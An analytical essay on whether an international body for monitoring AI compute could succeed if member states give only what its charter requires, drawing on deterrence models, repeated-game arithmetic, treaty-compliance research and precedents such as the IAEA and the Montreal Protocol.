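# Whether an International Body for Monitoring AI Compute Can Work If Its Members Do Only What Its Charter Requires

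## What a compute monitoring body needs besides its formal powers

Compute is the hardware used to train and run AI models, and the operations it performs. Several proposals would create an international organisation to check how states and companies use large amounts of it, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks on nuclear material. The idea reached a wide public in spring 2023, when OpenAI cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed them. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single institution had faded within a year, partly because of rivalry between the major powers and partly because AI raises too many different problems for one body.

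Proposals for a monitoring body tend to concentrate on what the body would be entitled to do. This leaves open whether it could achieve its aims if its members gave it only what the charter required. An inspectorate can have every formal right and still have nobody willing to tell it where to look or to act on what it reports.

### Why compute

Developers train a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting it a little each time. This work is arithmetic, so it can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times more. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so regulators use these totals as a rough proxy for what it might be able to do. *Legal Challenges to Compute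 Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes two such rules. The EU's AI Act applies stricter duties from 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶.

Chips are much easier to police than the other ingredients of AI because they are physical objects, while data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through compute on this difference. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders have a chance of noticing it. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and inspectors can count the chips and the operations they perform.

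The hardware also comes from very few firms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, where each controlled dual-use item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

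Large data centres are also hard to hide from satellites. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia AI chips usually used as a yardstick, draws about 10 megawatts and sheds the heat through cooling towers or chiller plants that are unusual for a building its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. The International Energy Agency (an energy forecaster, unrelated to the IAEA) has used satellite images to follow the construction of 93 large AI data centres, according to TRT Haber's *Veri merkezleri 2030'a kadar yüzde 70 daha fazla karbon emisyonu yaratacak*.

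Smaller sites are less visible. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning. Belfield concedes that the approach would lose much of its point if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made big clusters unnecessary. Koopmanschap and Barten think both trends are already under way, so any treaty threshold would have to fall over time, and inspectors would have to find smaller sites.

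### What exists in December 2026

No international body has powers to monitor compute as of December 2026. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, meant to give governments a shared body of evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country can speak. Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that states should use both to work toward a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A day earlier, at a summit in Barbados, he had urged states to develop that framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In July, China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization to address AI governance from the Global South's viewpoint, as Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide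 How to Govern AI* describes. The UN General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on AI on 15 December, and Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists the power to enforce rules among the matters still unsettled.

The IAEA, the nuclear precedent for such a body, took about eleven years to establish. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first US proposals for international control in 1946 to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, three more to negotiate the agency's statute, and another before it came into force. They also judge that the main constraint on governing compute is political rather than technological.

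### Formal powers and member conduct

A compute monitoring body's formal powers are those its charter grants. They might include requiring each member to list its large data centres, sending inspectors into those sites, asking chip makers for sales records, and publishing a finding that a member broke the rules.

Member conduct means the things states do that the charter does not require. For example, an intelligence service might share a satellite photograph it would rather keep secret, or a finance ministry might pay for extra inspectors in a year when the budget runs short. A government might vote to penalise an important trading partner, or accept a finding that means its biggest AI company loses a year's work.

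A monitoring body's formal powers can be hard to separate from the other things it needs. For example, a charter can oblige a member to admit inspectors within 48 hours, but the member's consulate can still take a month to process their visas.

### A hidden cluster, step by step

Suppose a charter requires members to declare every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents. One member has declared its known data centres and let inspectors into them, but another member's intelligence service suspects that the first member is also running an undeclared cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents in a compound listed in the local register as a cryptocurrency mine.

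A cryptocurrency mine is a plausible cover for the cluster because mines also draw heavy, steady power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US figures of 137 sites with a combined 10,275 megawatts, an average of about 75 megawatts each, and the cluster would need roughly 50. If each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and manages 40 per cent of that in practice, the cluster would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months.

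Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would find it difficult to hide a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000. They base their rough upper bound on chip sales records. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Further tracing would probably still leave about a million unaccounted for, twenty times as many as this case requires.

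Six things have to happen before the rule produces any result. In the table below, "secretariat" means the body's permanent staff, not the member states that vote in it.

| Step | In the hidden-cluster case | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | The member lists its large sites and leaves this one out | The suspected member |
| Detect | Someone notices power use, chip purchases or building work that does not fit | The secretariat in part; otherwise members, companies and informants |
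| Inspect | Inspectors ask to enter the compound | The secretariat asks; the suspected member opens the gate or keeps it shut |
| Find | Staff weigh the evidence and report whether a breach occurred | The secretariat |
| Decide | Member states vote on whether to act | The members |
| Respond | Governments cut off chip sales, impose sanctions or do nothing | The members |

The finding is the only step the secretariat fully controls, and even that depends on what the earlier steps produced. Much of detection depends on voluntary cooperation. Satellites can observe a site without anyone's permission, but surveillance aircraft need access to airspace, which the suspected state can refuse, and getting electricity records requires a cooperative utility company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' private documents can also help reveal a hidden site, but the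 suppliers would have to hand them over.

A monitoring body also needs intelligence from its members, because its secretariat can hardly conduct espionage itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START expressly allow each party to watch the other with its own satellites and sensors, and forbid interference with them. A charter can grant that permission as a formal power, but the body would still depend on members choosing to share what their satellites saw, at the risk of revealing how good those satellites are.

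The technical literature covers the last two steps less thoroughly. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, and leave open what response should follow and who would run the regime.

### A simple model of deterrence

A charter works best if the member never builds the cluster in the first place. Whether it does so depends, in the simplest model, on four quantities. A state breaks the rule if

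G > p × q × L

where G is its gain from the breach, p is the chance of detection, q is the chance that the other members then act, and L is the loss they impose when they do. In terms of the table, p covers the steps as far as the finding, and q and L cover what the members do with it.

Suppose a state would gain 20 units from building a cluster and lose 100 if the other members detected it and acted. If the chance of detection is 0.3 and the chance that members act on a detection is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6, and the state builds the cluster. If the members spend heavily on monitoring and raise the chance of detection to 0.9, the expected loss rises to 18, which is still less than the gain. If they instead leave detection at 0.3 and raise the chance of action to 0.8, the expected loss is 24, which exceeds the gain, and the state has no reason to build.

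The formula treats p and q exactly alike, so this example does not show that political will matters more than inspection. Raising q did more here only because q started lower: each rose by 0.6, which tripled p but quadrupled q. If the starting values were swapped, improving detection would do more. However good the monitoring, the expected loss can never exceed q × L. With q at 0.2, even certain detection brings the expected loss only to 20, which equals the gain. Likewise, the expected loss can never exceed p × L, however determined the members are to act. Much therefore depends on how low q is in practice, which no formula can determine.

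A heavier penalty that raised L to 400 would bring the expected loss to 24 if p and q kept their original values. But these quantities are not independent. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, which lose sales and supplies, so members may be less likely to vote for a harsher penalty.

Detection and action also affect each other. Reluctant members can use a doubtful finding as an excuse to vote against action, which is awkward to do when the finding is clear. An intelligence service that expects the vote to fail has little reason to expose its sources, so a low q also lowers p. False alarms, which are not included in the model, make this worse. Smaller clusters use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels, and a few embarrassing inspections of those buildings would make the next request harder to approve.

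The gain, G, is not fixed either, because a secret cluster is worth more to a state that believes its rivals have one. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes the related point that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A body that reassured its members could therefore lower G without punishing anyone.

Many states would also comply for reasons outside the model. Some have no wish to train an AI system near the threshold. Others would want the benefits of membership, and Belfield's scheme relies on this by making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance. The compliance of these states would be little evidence of whether the charter could restrain a state that badly wanted to cheat. This problem, called the selection effect, also makes it harder to judge how well existing inspectorates have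 worked, because a treaty can be credited with conduct that its signatories would have shown anyway.

People who accept that a monitoring body depends on its members still disagree about what to do. Some think formal powers achieve little without willing members because, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues, restraint rests on a trust that engineering cannot supply. Others think well-designed powers can make up for weak willingness. Wagman, for example, wants a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not need Washington and Beijing to trust each other. A third group would build cooperation first and ask for few formal powers. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, recommends roughly this, with a standards body modelled on those that govern global finance.

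## The case that formal powers achieve little without willing members

Doubts about what a charter can achieve on its own are much older than AI. Richard Gardner, an American lawyer and diplomat, raised them in *Sterling-Dollar Diplomacy* (1956), a history of British and American efforts to rebuild world trade after the Second World War. It covers the negotiations over the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, an American loan to Britain, and a charter for an International Trade Organization. None of them went as planned. The loan required Britain to let holders of sterling exchange it for dollars, but the arrangement collapsed in August 1947. In 1950, the US administration gave up on getting the trade charter through Congress. The Monetary Fund stood aside while the Marshall Plan financed Europe's recovery, according to a Carnegie Endowment history of the period.

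Gardner put part of the blame on "legalism". He thought the planners had looked for security in exact written commitments and neglected the daily work of agreeing on policy. In each case leaders announced broad aims, which officials then had to turn into clauses. Where the two sides disagreed, negotiators settled on escape clauses or on wording vague enough for each side to interpret differently. Each government then had to win support at home, and the two gave conflicting accounts of what they had signed. When circumstances changed, both were stuck with the text and their own accounts of it.

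A compute charter could have the same problem. Suppose it exempts training runs "for national security" because the United States and China cannot agree on anything narrower. Each government might tell its public that the exemption covers its own military work but not the other's. They would then dispute its meaning at the first inspection.

Gardner had not changed his mind much by the 1970s, and wrote in *The Hard Road to World Order* (1974) that the gap between the aims of international organisations and their capacities had never been larger. But aims are a demanding standard, because an institution can fall far short of them and still leave countries better off than they would have been without it. Kindleberger (1951), in *Bretton Woods Reappraised*, had already judged that the Fund and the Bank had failed by "the unfair test of maximum hopes".

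### Rules that states must choose to obey

A more sweeping version of the argument comes from realism, the school of thought that explains world politics mainly by states' competition for security. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) concluded that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". He assumes that no authority stands above states, that every state has some ability to hurt others, that no state can be certain what another intends, that states want above all to survive, and that they think strategically about how to do so. He argues that the rules reflect the distribution of power among the states that wrote them, and that states "themselves must choose to obey the rules they created", so nothing compels a state to keep a rule it comes to see as dangerous.

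He says that states cooperate frequently but that the institution deserves little of the credit. By this argument, a body that monitors compute would work only as long as Washington and Beijing both want restraint. The assumption about intentions is a particular problem for inspectors, who can count a country's chips but can't learn from the count what its government plans to do with them next year.

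Mearsheimer, however, was asking whether institutions prevent war, which is a much harder test than whether inspectors can find a data centre. His critics also disputed the history. The political scientist John Ruggie replied in 1995 that American policymakers after 1945 had institutional goals as well as concerns about the balance of power. They supported the UN, NATO and European unification, he argued, and realists consistently opposed them. If Ruggie is right, the most powerful state of the time thought institutions would do something for it that power alone would not.

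### What high compliance proves

The most careful version of the sceptical case concerns the evidence on treaty compliance. By the early 1990s several scholars had found that states mostly comply with their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They concluded that enforcement matters less than help and discussion. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted these findings but disagreed that enforcement matters less.

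Their objection is the selection effect, which they illustrate with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either district and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what they commit to, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

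Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Many well-kept treaties are shallow by this measure. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They also cite research finding that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals required cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

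A compute charter that only required members to list their largest data centres would probably be shallow too, since satellites can detect most of those sites anyway. Ten years of near-perfect compliance with it would be weak evidence that members would obey a cap on training runs.

Deep agreements have a worse compliance record. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious and most violated arms control agreement ever made. Italy's cruiser *Gorizia* and Japan's *Atago* were each 20 per cent larger than announced. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding to those it knew about or suspected, so both p and q in the deterrence model above were low.

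From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit. New rules then required owners to fit separate ballast tanks, and nearly all complied, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port, and officials could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues take this as evidence that enforcement works. It is also evidence that good design can reduce how willing members need to be, because a government needs much less willingness to hold one ship in port than to sanction another country.

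The paper shows that deep agreements usually need penalties, whether a charter provides for them or states impose them on their own. It does not show that formal powers are useless. It also suggests why charters so often lack penalties. Political leaders know that pressure from an industry at home may one day make them want to break the rules, so they prefer penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to allow an occasional breach. A government that expects its own AI companies to push against a compute limit has the same reason to keep the penalties mild. In that case, the charter's powers would be weak because members were unwilling to accept stronger ones, and better drafting would not change that.

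### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

This argument follows the logic of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states have promised to limit their training runs, and each decides every year whether to keep the promise. If both keep it, each receives a payoff R. If one breaks it while the other keeps it, the cheat receives T, the temptation payoff, which is larger than R. If both break it, each receives P, which is smaller than R. A state that keeps the promise while the other breaks it does worst of all. In a single year, breaking the promise gives a state a higher payoff whatever the other state does.

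Repetition changes the calculation, since a state that cheats this year may lose the other's cooperation next year. The harshest possible threat is the "grim strategy", in which a state cooperates until the other cheats once and then never cooperates again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next year compared with this year. Keeping the promise for ever is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

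Cheating brings T once and P in every year after that, which is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ)

The promise holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Rearranged, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If the payoff from cheating rises to T = 9, the threshold becomes 6/8, or 0.75. For a state whose patience, δ, is 0.6, keeping the promise is worth 7.5 in both cases. Cheating is worth 6.5 when T is 5 and 10.5 when T is 9, so the state keeps the first agreement and breaks the second.

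Believing that a lead in AI is decisive has the same effect as a larger payoff from cheating (T), even if the belief is false. A government that sees AI as one useful technology among many expects a year of secret training to bring somewhat better products and weapons. It would value that year far more if it thought the first country to reach some level of AI would stay ahead for good. The Australian Institute of International Affairs draws a parallel with nuclear weapons, which states pursued more out of fear that their rivals would get them first than out of scientific ambition.

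The belief can also weaken the punishment. In the formula, the cheat's payoff falls to P once the agreement collapses, but a state with a lasting lead might do better. If each later year were worth 3 to it, as much as under cooperation, then with T = 9 the threshold would be (9 − 3) / (9 − 3) = 1, and no state that discounted the future at all would keep its promise.

Downs and colleagues use a version of this model in which the treaty's ambition can vary. Two states begin with tariffs of 100 per cent and give next year almost the same weight as this one (δ = 0.95). To sustain a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, they need to threaten only two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut larger than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. These figures depend on the model's assumed payoffs, so only the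 general pattern applies to compute.

### Organisations that survive without doing their job

Members that lose interest in an organisation sometimes close it. More than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 have ceased to exist, according to *Death of international organizations*. But many others carry on without achieving much.

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to measure how many international economic organisations were alive, dead or "zombies". Her sample was 70 organisations between 1948 and 2013, all with a secretariat or headquarters and all meant to promote free trade among their members. She judged their activity from the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, which records whether a body is active and how often it meets. To judge their output, she used a gravity model, a standard method in economics that predicts how much two countries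 should trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and links such as a shared border or language. An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as the model predicted. It was a zombie if it was still active but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if the *Yearbook* listed it as inactive or did not list it.

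The test classed about 52 per cent as alive, 10 per cent as dead and 38 per cent as zombies. These appear to be shares of all the yearly observations, since an organisation can move between categories, so they do not mean that 38 per cent of the organisations were permanently dormant. The test is also rough, because a war or a bad harvest can push trade below the prediction and some other agreement can push it above.

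Gray's explanation only partly fits the sceptical case. She found that organisations did better when their staff had real autonomy and when the secretariat was in a city where capable people wanted to live. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its own employees, which ranged from nothing in Brussels to 50 per cent in Freetown. The Caribbean trade body CARICOM has its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, a reasonable choice when the country was relatively well off. As the city became poorer and more violent, the secretariat had trouble filling its senior posts. This can happen even when members are still interested. Autonomy fits the sceptical case better, because Gray scored how much of it staff had in practice, and members can withhold autonomy they have formally granted.

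In a 2026 policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray sorts organisations into four categories (life, stagnation, change, and decline or death) by comparing their meetings and activity with their own past record. This method would help to identify a compute body that was declining, but it would be less useful for one that had never worked, because such a body would have no better past to compare with.

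### False assurance

The sceptical case is stronger if a weakly backed body is worse than none. Hardly anyone relies on a defunct organisation, but a dormant inspectorate still publishes an annual report, which governments may treat as proof that all is well.

A clean report from a weak inspectorate is little evidence that a country has no hidden cluster. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a country has one, and that inspectors would find an existing cluster 30 per cent of the time. If they report nothing, the chance of a hidden cluster falls only to about 15 per cent. With inspectors who would find it 90 per cent of the time, the chance would fall to about 2 per cent, though the two reports might look exactly alike.

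The body could also displace better monitoring. Suppose one country's intelligence service has a 40 per cent chance of finding the cluster and the inspectors, working independently, have a 30 per cent chance. If both look, the chance that at least one finds it is 58 per cent. If the country's government decides that the inspectors are enough and moves its analysts elsewhere, the chance falls to 30 per cent, which is lower than before the body existed.

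How much this matters depends on who believes the report. The United States and China would be unlikely to stop watching each other because a secretariat had found nothing. Smaller countries have fewer ways to check its findings, and legislators anywhere might lose interest in stricter rules once an international body appeared to be handling the problem. If its members allowed it, the secretariat could limit the damage by publishing which sites it had been unable to visit and how likely it was to have missed something.

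### Replies

Weak organisations sometimes become strong ones. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, achieved little in trade. In 1990 it turned to security and intervened in Liberia's civil war, and Gray notes that it now has what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, held its first full meeting in eighteen years in 2012, after the Arab Spring. The Australian Institute of International Affairs hopes for something similar in AI, and suggests starting with limits that benefit each country whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal decisions, so that governments build a record of keeping them.

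These organisations may have revived because their members' politics changed, but governments can act on such a change more easily when a body already exists. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global AI governance may become feasible only in a crisis. If a crisis came, a small inspectorate with trained staff and agreed procedures could expand much faster than governments could negotiate a new one.

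Information can also be valuable when nobody enforces anything. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whose work Downs and colleagues criticise, argued that a high chance of discovery makes a violation less rewarding in itself, and so deters it whether or not sanctions follow. A secret cluster loses much of its value once rivals know about it and can speed up their own work. The repeated game points the same way. If cheating stays hidden for k years, the cheat collects T for k years, and the threshold for δ rises to the k-th root of (T − R) / (T − P). With R = 3 and P = 1 as before, the thresholds are:

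| Years before the other state finds out | T = 5 | T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Inspectors who cut the delay from four years to one would therefore make the agreement much easier to sustain, even if they had no power to punish anyone. The other state can impose the punishment without a vote by resuming its own training.

Downs and colleagues doubt that openness alone is enough when the stakes are high. In international fisheries, they argue, the gains from cheating are too large for it to offset. They also cite the strategist Fred Iklé, who asked in the title of a 1961 article what happens after detection. In the compute game, if the threat fails to deter, carrying it out returns both states to the race that the charter was meant to prevent.

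Sceptics also have trouble defining "willing" in advance. If a monitoring body succeeds, they can say that its members must have been willing, and if it fails, that they were not. Downs and colleagues come close to this problem with the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War. The START treaty cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent without any provision for enforcement, which looks like a clear exception to their rule. They accept that it may be one, but suggest that the treaty was shallower than it looks because the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept the weapons no longer existed. That may be right, but the same argument could explain away almost any deep treaty that worked. Downs and colleagues admit that governments' real preferences are very hard to observe.

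The claim is testable only if its supporters choose their signs of willingness beforehand. They could look at whether members had paid their dues in full, or had shared intelligence in earlier cases when doing so was against their interests. Gray's study included one such sign, how closely members voted together at the UN, and it had no clear relation to whether an organisation became a zombie. That is only weak evidence against the claim, though, since governments give up very little in most UN votes.

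## The case that well-designed powers can make up for weak willingness

Institutionalists, who have long argued with realists about international organisations, accept much of the sceptics' picture of how states behave. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane assumed that governments are selfish and calculating, and that no world authority can make them keep their word. In a later reply to Mearsheimer, he called institutionalism "utilitarian and rationalistic", like realism. But he thought that selfish governments often fail to reach agreements that would benefit all of them, and that institutions can remove some of the obstacles.

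Keohane illustrates the problem with a paint factory whose soot dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry clothes indoors. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that the owners would strike a deal even if the law let the factory pollute. The laundry could pay the factory $15,000 to clean up, and both would be better off. Such a deal requires clear legal liability, full information and costless bargaining, and Keohane points out that none of these conditions holds between states.

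An institution makes bargaining easier because governments don't have to settle the procedure again for every question. If a compute charter already defined an H100-equivalent and set the rules for site visits, nobody would need to argue about them during a dispute over a suspected cluster. An institution can also give all its members the same information. Keohane compares a wary government to the buyer of a used car, who may turn down a good car because only the seller knows its condition. Secretive governments suffer from this too, since their partners give less weight to promises they can't check.

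Reputation matters because a government that breaks one agreement finds the next one harder to get. In the repeated game described above, the state with a patience (δ) of 0.6 gained 3 by cheating when the temptation was high. Suppose that by cheating it would also lose other agreements worth 2 a year, starting next year. Their value today is 2 × 0.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 3, which cancels the gain, and any larger loss would make the state keep its promise.

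Keohane cites the legal scholar Philip Heymann's point that reputation restrains a government only when its actions are not secret and others can still retaliate. A hidden compute cluster does not harm its owner's reputation until someone finds it. Keohane puts little faith in retaliation, because a breach that hurts many countries slightly gives none of them much reason to respond.

He also argued that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, because officials come to rely on the contacts and information they provide. That helps the IAEA more than it would help a compute body, which governments would have to build from nothing. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) suggests that formal treaty commitments were easier to secure at the end of the Second World War than now.

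Keohane's institutions include informal understandings with no staff. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, asked what a formal organisation adds. They singled out centralisation, meaning that one permanent body does the common work, and independence, meaning that this body has some freedom from its members in doing it. Both would matter for inspecting data centres. China might admit inspectors employed by a neutral secretariat even though it would never admit American officials, and other countries might believe a finding from that secretariat even though they would dismiss the same finding from the CIA.

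### Design tools and the steps they strengthen

Keohane thought that states rarely enforce international rules automatically. Some supporters of strong charters go further and want drafters to build in consequences that reluctant members would not vote for later.

An **automatic trigger** imposes a penalty without a vote. For example, a charter might provide that if a member keeps inspectors out of a site for 14 days, the others must stop selling it advanced chips. This strengthens the "decide" step in the hidden-cluster case, but governments that would have voted against a penalty can instead press the secretariat to report that the delay lasted only 13 days. A trigger is therefore safer when it depends on a fact that is hard to dispute, such as whether a gate was locked, than when it depends on a judgement about what the chips inside were computing.

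Voting rules can also strengthen the decision. Suppose a body has 20 members, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of favouring action against a cheat.

| Rule | Chance that action goes ahead |
|---|---|
| All 20 must agree | 0.004% |
| Two-thirds must agree (14 votes) | 25% |
| A majority must agree (11 votes) | 76% |
| Action goes ahead unless all 20 vote to stop it | Almost 100% |

The last rule is negative consensus, which the World Trade Organization uses for its dispute rulings. With the first figures from the deterrence example (a gain of 20, a loss of 100 and a 30 per cent chance of detection), the expected loss is 7.5 under the two-thirds rule and about 23 under the majority rule. The state therefore builds the cluster under the two-thirds rule but not under the majority rule, although the members are equally willing in both cases.

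Real votes are less independent than this, because allies vote together and small countries follow large ones. Members also have to carry out their decisions. If they carried out only four in five, the expected loss under the majority rule would fall to about 18, and the state would build the cluster after all.

**Benefits that stop on breach** strengthen the response. Exporting countries could license advanced chips for six months at a time and renew the licence only if the secretariat certified that the buyer had met its duties. The supply would then stop if members did nothing, whereas an ordinary sanctions clause penalises a breach only if members act. Some recent US trade deals have a looser version of this arrangement. *Comparing the Enforcement Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) describes an agreement with Bangladesh that lets Washington reimpose the tariff rate it set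 in April 2025, and notes that the agreement makes the United States the enforcer. Beijing could see a compute charter that relied on chip licences in much the same way, since the United States and its allies control most of the supply.

**Trade limits on outsiders** penalize countries that stay out of the treaty, which would otherwise have no duty to declare anything. Suppose a country would gain 20 by staying out, but lose 4 for each of its ten main trading partners that joined and stopped trading the controlled goods with it. If four partners joined, it would lose only 16 and so would stay out. Once six had joined, staying out would mean losing 24, so it would join too, increasing the pressure on the next country. The limits can therefore bring in reluctant states once enough others have joined, but the first members need another reason to join.

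Secure funding strengthens detection and inspection, which members could otherwise weaken by paying late. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes that developers buy permits at auction for their largest training runs, with some of the money going to audits. If permits for 200 runs a year sold for $500,000 each, the auction would raise $100 million without any finance ministry's approval. However, a body funded by permit sales loses income whenever it restricts the number of runs.

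### What studies of treaties have found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) report the broadest statistical test of treaty design. They searched 11 databases for quantitative studies of treaties involving more than two countries, and kept 224 of 24,096 records. Of these studies, 82 had enough data to combine, which gave 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties. The treaties covered trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security.

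Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Some others may have done harm. In their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face little penalty for breaking them.

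The study also compared four features of treaty design outside trade and finance. Treaties with enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement provisions.

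That is a strong conclusion to draw from very few treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement provisions, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. The finding about enforcement outside trade rests on those two environmental treaties, and anything else they had in common could explain it. The study includes no security treaty with enforcement provisions, the kind of treaty a compute charter would most resemble.

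The trade results also fit poorly with the view that penalties made the treaties effective. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was among the best performers, yet Keohane reported in 1984 that its members had used its retaliation provisions only once, and ineffectively. The provisions may still have deterred breaches. But countries also gain directly from trade, so they have less reason to resist a trade treaty than one that requires them to give up a military advantage.

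Selection effects are a further problem, because governments may accept penalties mostly where they already intend to comply. Hoffman and colleagues judged only two of the 82 studies to be at serious risk of bias, but even flawless studies of single treaties would not make the treaties comparable with each other. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins dealt with part of the selection problem. Responding to a critic who thought selection explained an apparent treaty effect, they matched countries that had made the commitment with similar countries that had not, and still found a substantial effect. But matching can adjust only for differences that researchers can measure, which do not include a government's private intentions.

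Part of the apparent success of trade treaties could also reflect more data. To combine the studies, the team converted their results to Z-statistics, which usually divide an estimated effect by its margin of error. With four times as much data, the margin of error roughly halves and the Z-statistic roughly doubles, even if the treaty had the same effect. Trade researchers often have figures for thousands of pairs of countries over many years.

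Timing also counts against the legal explanation. Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, reports much smaller effects in studies of ratification and none in studies of entry into force. If binding penalties had caused the improvement, we would expect to see it once they became binding. Hoffman thinks negotiating and signing a treaty changes what governments regard as normal. Governments may also have signed because they were already changing their policies.

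Taken at face value, the result on oversight counts against any monitoring body and against Keohane's argument about information, but it may be misleading. Negotiators are likely to ask for more oversight where they trust each other least, and those treaties would probably do worse anyway. The study's finding that smaller negotiating forums did better has a similar weakness, since a few like-minded countries are easier to satisfy as well as easier to bring together.

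### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better example of the design tools at work. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Countries have since phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article on Earth.org.

Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and the ban extends to some products that contain them. The ban threatened the exports of outside countries that sold refrigerators or cars with air conditioning. South Korea joined in 1992, and many accounts give the trade limits much of the credit.

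Members can also tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new schedule binds every member without further ratification. In practice, members have made these changes by consensus, but a government that held out knew it could be outvoted.

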